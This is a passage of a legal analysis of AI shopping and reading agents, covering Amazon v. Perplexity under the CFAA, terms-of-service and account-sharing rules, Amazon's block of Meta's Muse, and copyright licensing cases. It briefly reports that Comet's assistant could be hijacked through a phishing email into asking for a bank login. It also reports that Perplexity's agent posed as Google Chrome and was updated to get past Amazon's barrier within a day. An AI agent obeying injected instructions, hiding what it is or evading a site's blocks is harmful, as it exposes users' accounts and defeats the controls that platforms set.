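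### How the appeals court reasoned

On August 4, 2026, the panel lifted the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Under *Van Buren*, accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it, such as a file or database. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions but had no direct contact with Amazon's servers. The judges held that these activities alone didn't amount to entry.

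The panel also rejected the idea that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant, as a burglar might send a remote-controlled device through a window. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," Smith wrote. The panel therefore concluded that the user, not the Assistant, accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

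This part of the reasoning proves less than it seems to. The legal definition of "whoever" that the panel quoted includes corporations and companies, so Perplexity is a person for this purpose, just as the shopper is. Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. The panel observed that it relies on direction from the user and on instructions from Perplexity's servers, which is consistent with either answer. The shopper decides to buy ink, and Perplexity's system works out how to navigate the store. The finding that her own browser, on her own computer, sends the requests makes the access more hers than Perplexity's.

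The judges then applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the same words define the crime. The panel thought that holding Perplexity liable would require a new reading of the CFAA, far from its purpose of preventing hacking. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, the customers who asked it to shop might also be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted that. This is a stronger reason than the dictionary meaning of "whoever", and it doesn't depend on where anyone's computers are.

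Amazon's claim under California law failed on the same ground. The panel accepted that the CDAFA may define access more broadly, but held that the inquiry still concerns "the person accessing or causing the access", and that the user was that person. This conclusion is open to doubt, because more than one person can cause access, and Perplexity's instructions help cause nearly every page request the Assistant makes. Perplexity might have won the state claim anyway under *Rimini*, since its users were allowed to buy things from Amazon and Amazon objected to how they did it.

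The judges were also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon feared that the Assistant would give shoppers a worse experience, for example by missing the best price. The panel found this abstract compared with the damage to a store's reputation when customers don't receive what they ordered, and expected shoppers to blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. It also found the evidence of security risks limited. An injunction, Smith wrote, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

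### Why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case

A three-judge panel can't simply discard an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Smith pointed out that the court in *Power Ventures* had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook's computers. The court spent most of its analysis on authorization, so the case remains good law on whether a visitor needs the platform's permission as well as the user's, but offers little help in deciding who the visitor is. Cooley adds that the facts differ, because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

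*Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal trial court in California, was a more favorable precedent for Perplexity. BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice, collected data that Meta had already sent to the extension's users, and the trial court found that the extension wasn't accessing Meta's servers. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, so *BrandTotal* didn't settle the matter. But neither Perplexity's servers nor BrandTotal's communicated directly with the platform's servers.

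Some other old cases are harder to reconcile with the view that the person who runs the software is always the one who acts. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software for buying up scarce concert tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, RMG gave the software to ticket brokers, who ran it themselves, while RMG relayed their purchase requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, though on that view it should perhaps have pursued the brokers. Goldman suggests that the two rulings can be reconciled if a provider becomes responsible once it helps enough, but nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

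### What the ruling left undecided

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The holding covers only "access" under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence then before the court. The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges were predicting who would win, and their prediction could turn out wrong on a fuller record.

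The panel also ruled only on access, without deciding whether anyone had authorization. It did not hold that an agent inherits its user's right to enter a store. If the shopper is the visitor, no right has to pass from her to anyone else. The argument for inheritance starts from the premise that she may use the store through an agent, and the court didn't rule on that.

Amazon could still bring other claims. WSGR Data Advisor mentions interference with property or contracts, and violations of the copyright rules against circumventing technical locks. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

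Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reported Amazon's argument that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, and that the ruling might "occupy the field" because there was so little other case law. The worry about the ruling's influence was reasonable, but the objection to the standard of review was harder to sustain. An appeals court reviewing an injunction may correct a trial judge who has used the wrong legal rule, and the meaning of "access" is a question of law. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

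The evidence may change, however. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 alleging that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's store, contrary to what Perplexity told the appeals court. If Amazon can prove this, Perplexity will lose the fact on which the ruling mainly rests.

Courts outside the western states don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but there are signs that some would read the CFAA narrowly too. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and its neighbours, declined to extend the law to violations of computer-use policies, partly because employers could bring many other claims, such as breach of contract and fraud. A store that brought a hacking claim over a breach of its rule against AI agents would face the same objection there,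 though the case itself didn't involve agents.

### The same order from the provider's servers

Suppose the shopper gives the same instruction to an agent that runs in a browser on its provider's servers. The store receives the same money and ships the same cartridge to the same address.

The provider's computer now sends the requests to the store, so the provider loses the fact that helped Perplexity most. As a company, the provider counts as a person under the CFAA, and it can no longer argue that its machines never connected to the store's. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies that build agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their customers use.

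The panel didn't hold that such a provider would be the visitor. It left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry to Amazon's servers". Where an agent runs doesn't always determine who controls it. An agent in the shopper's own browser could act on a standing instruction to keep the house supplied and choose the products itself, while one in a remote browser could wait for her approval before every click. If control is what matters, the provider of the remote browser may have the better defence, even though its computer makes the connection.

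Copyright law offers some support for that view. Goldman compares the Perplexity ruling with *Cablevision*, a case about a company that let subscribers record television programmes on its equipment. The court held that the subscribers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By analogy, a shopper who orders ink through a rented computer is still the one who visits the store. But the subscribers chose the exact programme and the machine only recorded it, whereas an agent may have to compare products, fill in forms and decide what to do when the usual cartridge is sold out.

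If a court decides that the provider is the visitor, it must consider authorization under *Power Ventures*. A provider that the store has told to stay out would need the store's permission as well as the shopper's, but has only the shopper's. A provider that the store has never contacted is in a stronger position, because *Power Ventures* dealt with access after an express refusal. A provider is also safer if its remote agent only compares ink prices on pages that anyone can open, because it can cite *hiQ*. It has a weaker case once the agent signs in to the shopper's account.

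The provider could reply that *Van Buren* and *Rimini* protect it even there. The shopper's password still works, so the gate is up for her, and the store objects only to the software she sends through it. Wu makes this argument about Amazon's attempts to block the Assistant. He calls them "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code" because they targeted the tool and left the users' logins valid. The argument is good, but it requires a court to read *Power Ventures* narrowly, because Power lost that case even though Facebook's users also had working passwords.

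The rule of lenity may help the provider more. If a remote agent's visit is a crime, the shopper who ordered the ink has again helped to commit it. The panel was unwilling to put users at risk, and that concern applies to her as much as to a Comet user. A court that shares that concern has a reason to treat both orders alike, which is also the result of Wu's errand test.

One advantage of a rule based on location is that engineers can find out which machine contacted the store, while it is much harder to establish how far a company controlled an agent, or for whose benefit. But a strict location test would, oddly, make Perplexity safer from a hacking claim than OpenAI, even though OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests and Perplexity chose not to reveal when its Assistant was active. Wu adds that agents are increasingly moving onto their providers' computers, so the question the panel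 postponed is likely to come back soon.

### What the user still risks

The ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The panel didn't decide whether she is authorized to do so with a tool that Amazon forbids. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring computer-crime claims against Perplexity's users, and nothing in the ruling expressly prevents such claims.

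Such a claim would probably fail while her account is open. She has a valid login and is buying something that Amazon sells, and the reasoning in *Van Buren* and *Rimini* makes it hard to treat a rule about how she uses the site as a ban on accessing it. To sue her under the CFAA, Amazon would also have to show $5,000 in losses within a year, which her buying a few ink cartridges is unlikely to cause. That threshold doesn't protect her from a criminal charge, but the panel's remarks about users would give a prosecutor in the western states good reason to hesitate.

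If the store closes her account and tells her not to come back, she no longer has any permission of her own for an agent to use. If the agent opens a new account for her to get around the ban, her position begins to resemble that of Power Ventures after Facebook's refusal. Wu notes that Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of people who use agents against its rules, and that nothing in the court record suggested it had done this to anyone using the Assistant. Amazon would lose a paying customer with each closure, so it has a good reason to pursue the provider instead.

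## Terms of service and account-sharing rules

Amazon lost its injunction because the appeals court treated the shopper, not Perplexity, as the visitor to its store. But the shopper has a contract with Amazon, and the judges wrote in a footnote, quoted by Eric Goldman in his comments on McCarthy's post, that Amazon can still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". An agent's ink order can therefore be lawful under the CFAA and still break the shopper's contract with the store if the store's terms forbid the agent.

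### What the rules on agents require

The May 30, 2025 version of Amazon's *Conditions of Use* has unusually detailed rules for agents. It defines an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must identify itself at all times, and each request must include the word "Agent" and the agent's name. It may not imitate human typing, solve CAPTCHAs or get around a block, and it must answer truthfully if Amazon tries to find out whether it is human. Amazon can also forbid any agent access for any reason.

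In its first complaint against Perplexity, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon said it requires agents to identify themselves for safety, because they can act inside customers' password-protected accounts. The requirement is still in the version of Amazon's terms dated August 14, 2026, according to *Amazon Conditions of Use*, a page on ConductAtlas, which automatically tracks companies' terms.

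Amazon has applied similar rules to the businesses that sell through it since March 2026. Their agents must identify themselves, follow a new Agent Policy and stop if Amazon asks. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* points out that Amazon can cut off an agent without meeting any stated threshold or following any stated process.

Under the customer rules, an agent that identifies itself may shop until Amazon objects. eBay, by contrast, revised its user agreement in February 2026 so that its ban on robots expressly covers agents that buy things for people without its prior permission. A new provider's agent can therefore start shopping at Amazon right away but has to wait for eBay's permission. The two rules have the same effect once Amazon has told the provider to leave.

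LinkedIn comes close to banning automation outright, since its members may not use bots to read profiles or send messages. X directs automation to the APIs it publishes. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. They also report that platforms including WhatsApp and the *New York Times* have introduced clauses restricting automated access.

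### Is giving an agent a password "sharing an account"?

If a platform's terms don't mention agents, the closest rule is often a ban on account sharing. A clause that forbids letting "another person" use an account is hard to apply to software. It is usually meant to stop two people from using one subscription, and an agent that reads an article for a subscriber doesn't add a second reader. The platform has an extra user only if the agent's provider keeps the article for its other customers.

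Amazon's general terms don't ban account sharing. A customer accepts them for her household "and others who use any Amazon Service under your account", so Amazon evidently expects other people to use it. Her son can order ink through her account without breaking the terms. It would be odd to argue that an agent breaks them merely because it isn't the account holder, so Amazon has to rely on its separate section about agents.

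Rules against disclosing a password are mainly about security. Every extra copy of a password can leak, and the platform has to deal with the consequences. Amazon makes the customer responsible for keeping her "account and password" confidential and for restricting access to the account. Whether she breaks this rule depends on how her agent gets in:

- An agent in her own browser can use a login she has already made. In 2025 Perplexity's position was that it stored credentials locally, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If so, she hasn't told anyone her password.
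- With OpenAI's cloud browser, she types the password into a remote machine. OpenAI keeps the resulting cookie but not the password.
- Meta's Muse keeps the credentials themselves, in storage that belongs to Meta.

Read strictly, Amazon's clause covers the second and third arrangements, but it would also cover people who save their passwords with Apple or Google, which stores rarely object to. A more sensible test would be whether the company holding the password can log in with it. Many password managers encrypt passwords so that the company can't read them, whereas a provider that signs in when the customer isn't present has to be able to use the customer's password.

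An agent can create security risks even if the user never discloses a password. Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) on October 31, 2025, a few days before Amazon sued. The letter cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data, and that Comet had opened a malicious website from an obvious phishing email and then asked its user for her bank login. An attacker who can direct an agent inside a logged-in account doesn't need the password. A rule about disclosing credentials doesn't address this risk, but a rule about agents could.

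Platforms also restrict account sharing so that they know whom to hold responsible. Amazon's customers accept responsibility for everything that happens under their accounts. If an agent orders twenty cartridges instead of one, Amazon can bill the customer and leave her to argue with the agent's provider. Amazon therefore doesn't need to ban agents to make someone pay for their mistakes. It has a better case for banning agents that imitate human typing, because this can hide signs that help a store spot a thief.

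Many streaming services limit an account to one household and expect people who live elsewhere to pay for their own. An agent that searches the catalogue and picks a film for the subscriber doesn't add a household, but it could still set off the service's checks, because a login from a data centre in another state may look like a login by a distant relative. If the subscriber has the agent sign in on her brother's television in another city, though, she is sharing her account just as she would be if she signed in herself.

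### Amazon blocks Muse

In September 2026 Amazon applied its rules to Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity. Meta had just launched Muse, a personal agent that can make purchases its user authorizes. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, in Meta's cloud. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined.

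Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on the evening of Sunday, September 20 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). According to Constantin, customers who had sent Muse to the store saw a popup warning that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would access its store, that the agent didn't identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and save customers' credentials. It also accused Muse of scraping account data and said that agents bypass its personalization, so customers see products unrelated to their shopping history.

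Some of these complaints have a stronger basis in the contract than others. If Muse concealed that it was an agent, it broke an explicit rule. Scraping account data could break another, because Amazon's licence to customers excludes copying account information for a third party's benefit. A court would have to decide whether Meta or the customer benefited. But the Conditions of Use of May 2025 don't require a provider to announce its plans before its agent uses the site, or a customer to look at Amazon's recommendations.

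Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which works with restaurants that choose to take part, and to an online travel agency that sells airline tickets. This treats Meta as a business seeking a partnership. Muse's users, however, already have Amazon accounts and send the agent to use them. A restaurant can refuse to join a delivery app and still hand food to a neighbour the customer has sent to collect it. The comparison works only if Muse is more like the app than the neighbour, and Amazon and Meta disagree about whether it is.

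Meta said in its launch announcement, before the block, that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because whatever a user shares goes into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. TechSpot finds Amazon's statements partly at odds with this. But both companies could be right, since Meta can store a password that its AI model never reads. That protects the customer if someone tricks the model into revealing secrets, but it doesn't resolve Amazon's complaint that another company is holding the password.

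Meta didn't respond when reporters asked about the block. The argument that customers may send agents wherever they have accounts would be awkward for Meta, because its own WhatsApp also restricts automated access.

Amazon has reasons other than security to keep agents out. TechSpot, citing Forbes, reports that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising the previous year, around a tenth of its total revenue, and an agent that skips sponsored products threatens that income. TechSpot also reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests so that sites can identify them, so Amazon probably objects to more than agents hiding what they are. A store with a commercial motive can still be right that an agent broke its rules, but the motive is a reason to check its safety claims carefully.

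### The amended complaint against Perplexity

Amazon filed its amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21, the day after the Muse block began and eleven days after the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling. Constantin reads both the complaint and the block as relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

This is a change of approach. Kaba's letter mentioned Amazon's Conditions of Use several times, mostly to show that Perplexity lacked permission, but based its legal demands on the CFAA and California's equivalent. Because the Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, a lack of permission now does little to support Amazon's claims under those laws. In a contract case, Amazon can base its claim on the terms themselves.

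Amazon now alleges that Perplexity's own servers contacted the store. Proof of this could revive the hacking claim. It could also help show that Perplexity accepted the Conditions of Use, which apply to anyone who uses Amazon's services. If only the customer's browser contacts the store, Perplexity can argue that the customer is the user and that Perplexity never agreed to the conditions. That argument is much harder to make if Perplexity's servers requested pages themselves.

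Amazon would still have to show that Perplexity agreed to the terms by using the store. US courts are more willing to hold visitors to a website's terms when they actually knew of the terms and carried on, and Amazon can point out that Perplexity knew. By Kaba's account, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer in August 2025 that agents had to identify themselves, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

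The letter also outlines a claim that wouldn't depend on the Conditions of Use. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, some of which had Amazon Prime, the paid membership. Kaba wrote that this broke the Prime terms and could make it hard for customers to return their purchases. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms.

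Those accounts are a much clearer case of sharing than Comet is. Several households were benefiting from one membership, and Perplexity, as the account holder, had accepted the terms itself. The promise to stay away would bind Perplexity directly if it amounted to a contract. Amazon would have to prove what Perplexity promised and what it received in return, and Kaba's letter gives only one side's version.

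Winning on contract could matter a great deal to Amazon because the company would need a new legal basis to regain the protections it lost on appeal. The March injunction had barred Perplexity from creating or using Amazon accounts for its agents and had ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the contract claims, and Amazon and Meta don't appear to have reached an agreement over Muse.

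### What a platform can claim, and from whom

The customer is the easiest person to hold to the terms, because she accepted them when she opened her account. Amazon doesn't need to sue her, because its terms allow it to cancel her order or close her account "in its sole discretion", even if she hasn't broken a rule. A lawsuit over one ink cartridge would make little sense, since damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and she paid full price. If Amazon claimed that it had lost the chance to show her an advertisement, that loss would be very small on one order and hard to prove.

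A court is also unlikely to hear such a case. Ten days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Amazon changed its terms to send disputes with customers to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. According to ConductAtlas, the terms require 60 days of negotiation before arbitration and make an exception for small-claims courts. Nothing suggests that Amazon made the change because of agents. But an arbitrator's decision in one customer's case doesn't bind anyone else, so arbitration is unlikely to establish a general right for customers to use agents.

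The arbitration clause could also work against Amazon. If Amazon argues that Meta accepted the Conditions of Use by sending Muse into the store, Meta can reply that it accepted the arbitration clause too. The Perplexity lawsuit avoids this problem because it began earlier. Vimal (2026), in *Amazon restores binding arbitration and blocks class-action suits*, reported that the new policy doesn't affect disputes that began before August 14.

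To hold a provider to its terms, a platform has to show that the provider accepted them itself, for instance by opening an account. The customer's agreement to the terms isn't enough. Even if the provider did accept them, the terms may not cover everything it does. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), as Pattison and colleagues summarize it, a federal court allowed a company to collect data from Meta's sites while logged out. A provider whose agent compares ink prices without signing in could cite that decision, though the wording of the store's terms would matter.

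If a provider never accepted the terms, the platform can accuse it of interfering with the customer's contract. Broadly, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity knew about the contract, deliberately caused customers to break it, and cost Amazon money by doing so. Courts may also require that the interference was improper, so Perplexity could argue that it was only offering a useful product.

This claim is most promising where the broken rule is the agent's duty to identify itself. Amazon requires a label in the user-agent string. An ordinary shopper can't add one, and Perplexity decides what Comet sends. Amazon had told Perplexity what the terms required, and Kaba claims in the letter that Amazon spent money tracing the agent and building defences against it. Perplexity could correctly answer that the customer chose to use an agent, but she probably didn't choose to have it disguised as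 Google Chrome.

The interference theory is uncomfortable for Amazon because it would have to argue that a great many of its own customers broke their contracts. Amazon would presumably add that Perplexity led them to do so.

A site's owner could also claim trespass, which doesn't require a contract. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a company whose software generated about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court rejected a trespass claim over mass emails to Intel's employees because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's computers. A provider whose agents check millions of prices every minute might do such harm, but one agent buying ink once a month does not.

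### What Ticketmaster won from RMG

*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), the case about software for ticket brokers, suggests how a platform might win against a software provider even if the provider's customers run the software. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against RMG after finding that Ticketmaster would probably win on several claims. None of those claims required the judge to decide that RMG, rather than the brokers, had broken into Ticketmaster's computers.

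RMG had itself used Ticketmaster's website and had probably breached the site's terms of use. The judge also thought RMG was probably liable under copyright law. Because RMG's software could get past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, the judge thought it was probably liable too under a separate law against supplying tools that defeat technical locks on copyrighted material. The hacking claim did not support the injunction because Ticketmaster hadn't shown enough loss.

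Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon, too, should win against Perplexity on theories other than hacking. The contract claim carries over fairly well if Amazon can show that Perplexity itself used the store. Amazon could also compare the CAPTCHA with the barrier that Perplexity allegedly got around within a day, but that comparison is weaker because the law on technical locks protects copyrighted works. Amazon put up its barrier to stop an agent from shopping, and any customer could read the same pages in another browser.

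The ticket case also involved harm to other buyers, because brokers who used RMG's software could take seats that fans would otherwise have bought. A shopper who sends an agent to buy an ink cartridge that is in stock doesn't keep anyone else from buying one, so a judge might be less inclined to extend the same legal theories to stop the agent's provider.

### Should unread terms decide?

Hardly anyone reads terms of service, and it may seem unreasonable for a paragraph near the end of a long document to determine whether a person can use an agent. Vimal reported, for example, that Amazon's August revision of its terms took effect immediately and that Amazon treated continued use of its services as agreement. A customer who placed an order later that day had, in Amazon's view, given up her right to join a class action.

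Terms can also be much broader than people expect. Read literally, Amazon's licence to its customers excludes "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices". A customer who writes down the prices of two cartridges to compare them has arguably exceeded the licence, though nobody would think she had done anything wrong. Goldman worries that if websites put up more barriers of this kind, people will risk serious legal trouble unless they check whether they are allowed to visit each site.

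Defenders of the terms can reply that companies couldn't contract with millions of customers if each one had to read every line. US courts generally require reasonable notice and some sign of agreement, but not proof that the customer read the terms. Goldman also acknowledges that Amazon made clear it didn't want Perplexity's agent, and that websites need some legal means of keeping out hostile software, though he expects them to claim more power than they need.

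The strength of the objection depends on who raises it. A shopper who has never seen a warning can fairly say she didn't know her new browser was breaking a rule about request labels. She can't say that once a popup has told her that Amazon doesn't allow the agent. Perplexity couldn't say it either, at least after Amazon's lawyers had written to it, and a company of Meta's size can be expected to read a store's terms before sending software to shop there.

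The customer who has seen the popup may still object that she can't negotiate. She can only stop using the agent or stop using Amazon, and if other stores adopt the same rule, shopping elsewhere won't help her. Pattison and colleagues have this complaint in mind when they criticize the "practically unlimited discretion" that existing terms, laws and practices give platforms to block agents. Clearer notice wouldn't satisfy them, because they object to platforms having the power to impose such a term at all.

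## Personal-use and per-person licences

Amazon's terms govern how customers may use its store. Newspapers, libraries and software companies deal in licences to use text or programs, and these licences often depend on who will use the material and for what purpose.

A licence can limit the purpose of use or the people who may use the product. Consumer subscriptions commonly limit purpose, allowing only "personal, non-commercial use". Software companies limit who has access by selling it for a "named user" or by the "seat", and university libraries buy journals for "authorized users", mostly their own students and staff.

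Using an agent can comply with a personal-use limit but raise doubts under a per-person limit, or the reverse. Suppose a woman subscribes to a newspaper and asks her agent to summarize a paywalled article about heat pumps because she wants one for her house. Her purpose is personal, but if the subscription is for her alone, the newspaper can question whether the agent's provider has become a second reader. Now suppose she works for a company that installs heat pumps and uses her agent to read the paper's coverage and plan the company's sales campaign. If the provider keeps nothing, she is still the only reader, but the use is commercial.

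### A paid helper for an unpaid purpose

*Great Minds v. Fedex Office & Print Servs., Inc* (2018) is good authority against the argument, which a newspaper might make, that a personal use stops being personal when a company charges for the agent. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, decided the case. Great Minds, a non-profit, gives away a school mathematics curriculum under a public licence that lets anyone copy it for purposes "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Some school districts paid FedEx to make their copies, and Great Minds demanded a royalty from FedEx.

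FedEx conceded that its copying was commercial and that it couldn't have relied on the licence in its own name. It still won because the judges treated it as the schools' agent. They saw no basis in the licence for distinguishing a school whose employees run the copier from one that sends the pages to a shop. They held that a licensee may use outside help unless the licence clearly rules it out. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result when Great Minds sued Office Depot, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Creative Interpretations of a Creative Commons License*.

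A provider's monthly fee therefore doesn't make the subscriber's reading commercial. But FedEx only made copies that the schools already had permission to make. A newspaper subscription may permit little more than reading, and a helper can't exercise a right that its customer lacks. The rule is also only a default. The judges noted that Great Minds could have written a licence that dealt with outside helpers, and a newspaper can do the same.

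### Reading, copying and keeping

Pattison and colleagues think that intellectual property law matters less for agents than for scrapers. That is true when an agent orders an ink cartridge, but less true when it opens a newspaper article, because the text is what the newspaper sells and the agent may do more with it than read it.

The agent first opens the page, as the subscriber would. Copyright owners don't control reading as such, so the newspaper has to rely on its paywall and contract. The subscriber has paid to get past the paywall. The agent then usually sends the text or a screenshot to the provider's servers, where the model writes the summary. Afterwards the provider may delete the article, keep it, or use it for someone else.

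In US law, the transfer to the servers makes a "copy" only if the article stays there for more than a "transitory duration". The leading decision on that duration is the Second Circuit's *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), known as *Cablevision*, which concerned recording television on a cable company's equipment. Every programme passed through temporary storage that kept each part for at most 1.2 seconds before overwriting it. The court held that this was too brief to make a copy, even though the whole programme went through. It contrasted this with a case about a repair firm that loaded software into a computer's memory, where it assumed the software had stayed for at least several minutes.

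The court set no exact threshold. A provider probably holds an article for longer than 1.2 seconds, since the model has to process all of it and write an answer. If the text then stays in the conversation history so the subscriber can ask follow-up questions, the provider can hardly call its presence transitory.

### Who made the copy?

Cablevision's hard disks also held complete recordings, which nobody doubted were copies. The judges attributed each copy to whoever had deliberately caused it to be made. Cablevision had designed and maintained the system, but the customer had ordered it to record a particular programme, so they concluded that the customer had made the copy. They distinguished copy shops where an employee takes the order and operates the machine, because there a person working for the shop decides to make the copy.

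An agent runs automatically, like the recorder, but interprets requests, like the employee. If the subscriber gives it a link and asks for a summary, she has ordered a copy of a particular article, and *Cablevision* fits well. If she asks what the paper has published about heat pumps this year and the agent opens thirty articles, she hasn't chosen any of them. The judges thought it mattered that Cablevision selected only the channels and had no control over which programmes they showed, whereas it picked the titles for its video-on-demand service itself. A provider whose software chooses the articles has more influence over what gets copied than Cablevision had.

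Still, the software chooses in response to her question and from a newspaper she subscribes to, so a court could reasonably call the thirty copies hers. That would be much harder to say of copies made before she asked. Nobody disputed that Cablevision itself did the temporary buffering, which happened whether or not any customer wanted a recording. By the same reasoning, a provider that stores popular articles before anyone asks about them makes those copies itself.

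The ruling in *Cablevision* that the subscriber made the copy doesn't establish that she was allowed to, or that the provider may help her. Cablevision had given up the defence of fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying. The television companies had given up any claim that Cablevision contributed to its customers' infringement, and the judges pointed to that kind of liability as the proper protection for copyright owners.

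In *Great Minds*, the plaintiff cited *Cablevision* to show that FedEx made the copies, but the Second Circuit said this didn't matter if the schools were entitled to request them. A provider can therefore admit that it copied the article and argue instead that it did so for the subscriber, under her licence. This is the better argument if the licence permits some copying and doesn't mention helpers. If the licence permits no copying, the provider must rely on fair use or another exception, such as those for disabled readers.

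Neither case helps a provider that reuses the article for other people. Cablevision kept each recording on disk space allotted to one customer and played it back only to her, and the Second Circuit relied on that when it held that the playback wasn't a performance "to the public". An article kept in one subscriber's private history fits that pattern, but one kept in a shared database doesn't. FedEx sold the schools a copying service for their own materials, and the judges distinguished it from shops that sold ready-made course packs to students. A provider that answers a non-subscriber's question from a saved article is closer to the course-pack shops. Its answer might not infringe copyright, because copyright doesn't protect facts and the model may restate them in new words, but the saved article is still a copy that the first subscriber didn't need.

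### Private copying through a company in Europe

European Union law allows member states to let individuals copy works for private use, for ends that are "neither directly nor indirectly commercial", provided that copyright owners receive fair compensation. In *VCAST v RTI* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what happens when a company helps someone make such copies.

VCAST was a British company that recorded free Italian television for its customers. A customer picked a programme on its website, VCAST received the broadcast through its own antennas, and the recording went into cloud storage that the customer had bought from another company. The court accepted that a person doesn't need to own the copying equipment and may have a third party provide the copying service. But VCAST's service fell outside the exception for private copying because it also supplied the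 programmes. VCAST was transmitting them to a new audience by new technical means, which required the broadcasters' consent, and the exception doesn't remove their right to control access.

The *VCAST* ruling differs from *Cablevision* less than it seems to. Both companies recorded whatever their customers chose, but Cablevision already had licences to deliver the channels to its customers' homes, while VCAST took the signal without permission.

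Under *VCAST*, an agent's position depends on where the article comes from. If the agent works in the subscriber's own browser, the newspaper delivers the article to her and the provider only helps her copy it, which is roughly the service the court allows. A provider that gives her articles from its own collection is in VCAST's position, even if she could have read them on the newspaper's site. An agent that uses a browser on the provider's servers falls between the two. The provider's machine receives the page, as VCAST's antennas received the broadcast, but the newspaper sends it there because she has logged in, and the provider offers no catalogue of its own.

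That question is too close for the judgment alone to settle, because the court's final answer refers broadly to a company "actively involving itself in the recording". According to *EU Copyright Law and the Cloud*, the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, thought the exception could generally cover copying in the cloud, though not VCAST's service. The judges ruled only on VCAST. The answer also varies by country, because member states don't have to adopt the exception, and Italy's version expressly barred third parties from making the copies.

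### What publishers and libraries can write into a licence

A publisher that dislikes these defaults can change its contract. Pattison and colleagues describe clauses such as "no use of content for machine learning or AI". A ban on training AI models doesn't prohibit an agent from summarizing an article, as long as the provider doesn't train on the article afterwards. A ban on any use "for AI" might cover the summary, although a subscriber could argue that using AI to summarize an article is not a use of the article "for AI". A publisher that wants to stop agents from summarizing for subscribers would do better to forbid its readers to put articles into outside AI tools.

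Such a clause would work differently in a university, where the library signs the licence and the student who opens a journal article has probably never seen it. She is an authorized user, but the company behind her agent usually isn't, and it may have no contract with the library. If her agent sends the article to that company in breach of the licence, the publisher will complain to the library, which may have to answer for a tool it didn't choose. A library has a practical reason to ask for a clause that permits AI tools which don't keep or train on the text, because it can then tell students which tools they may use.

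### Named users and indirect use

Business software has a longer history of disputes about people who use one program through another. In *SAP v. Diageo* (2017), the High Court in London considered a claim by the German software company SAP against the drinks company Diageo. Diageo ran its manufacturing, stock, accounts and staff records on mySAP ERP, and by November 2015 it had paid SAP between £50 million and £61 million in fees, according to RPC's *Software licensing* (2017). The fees depended largely on the number of named users. The contract's definition of a named user covered people authorized "to access the software directly or indirectly", according to Pillsbury's *SAP's Licensing Time Bomb*.

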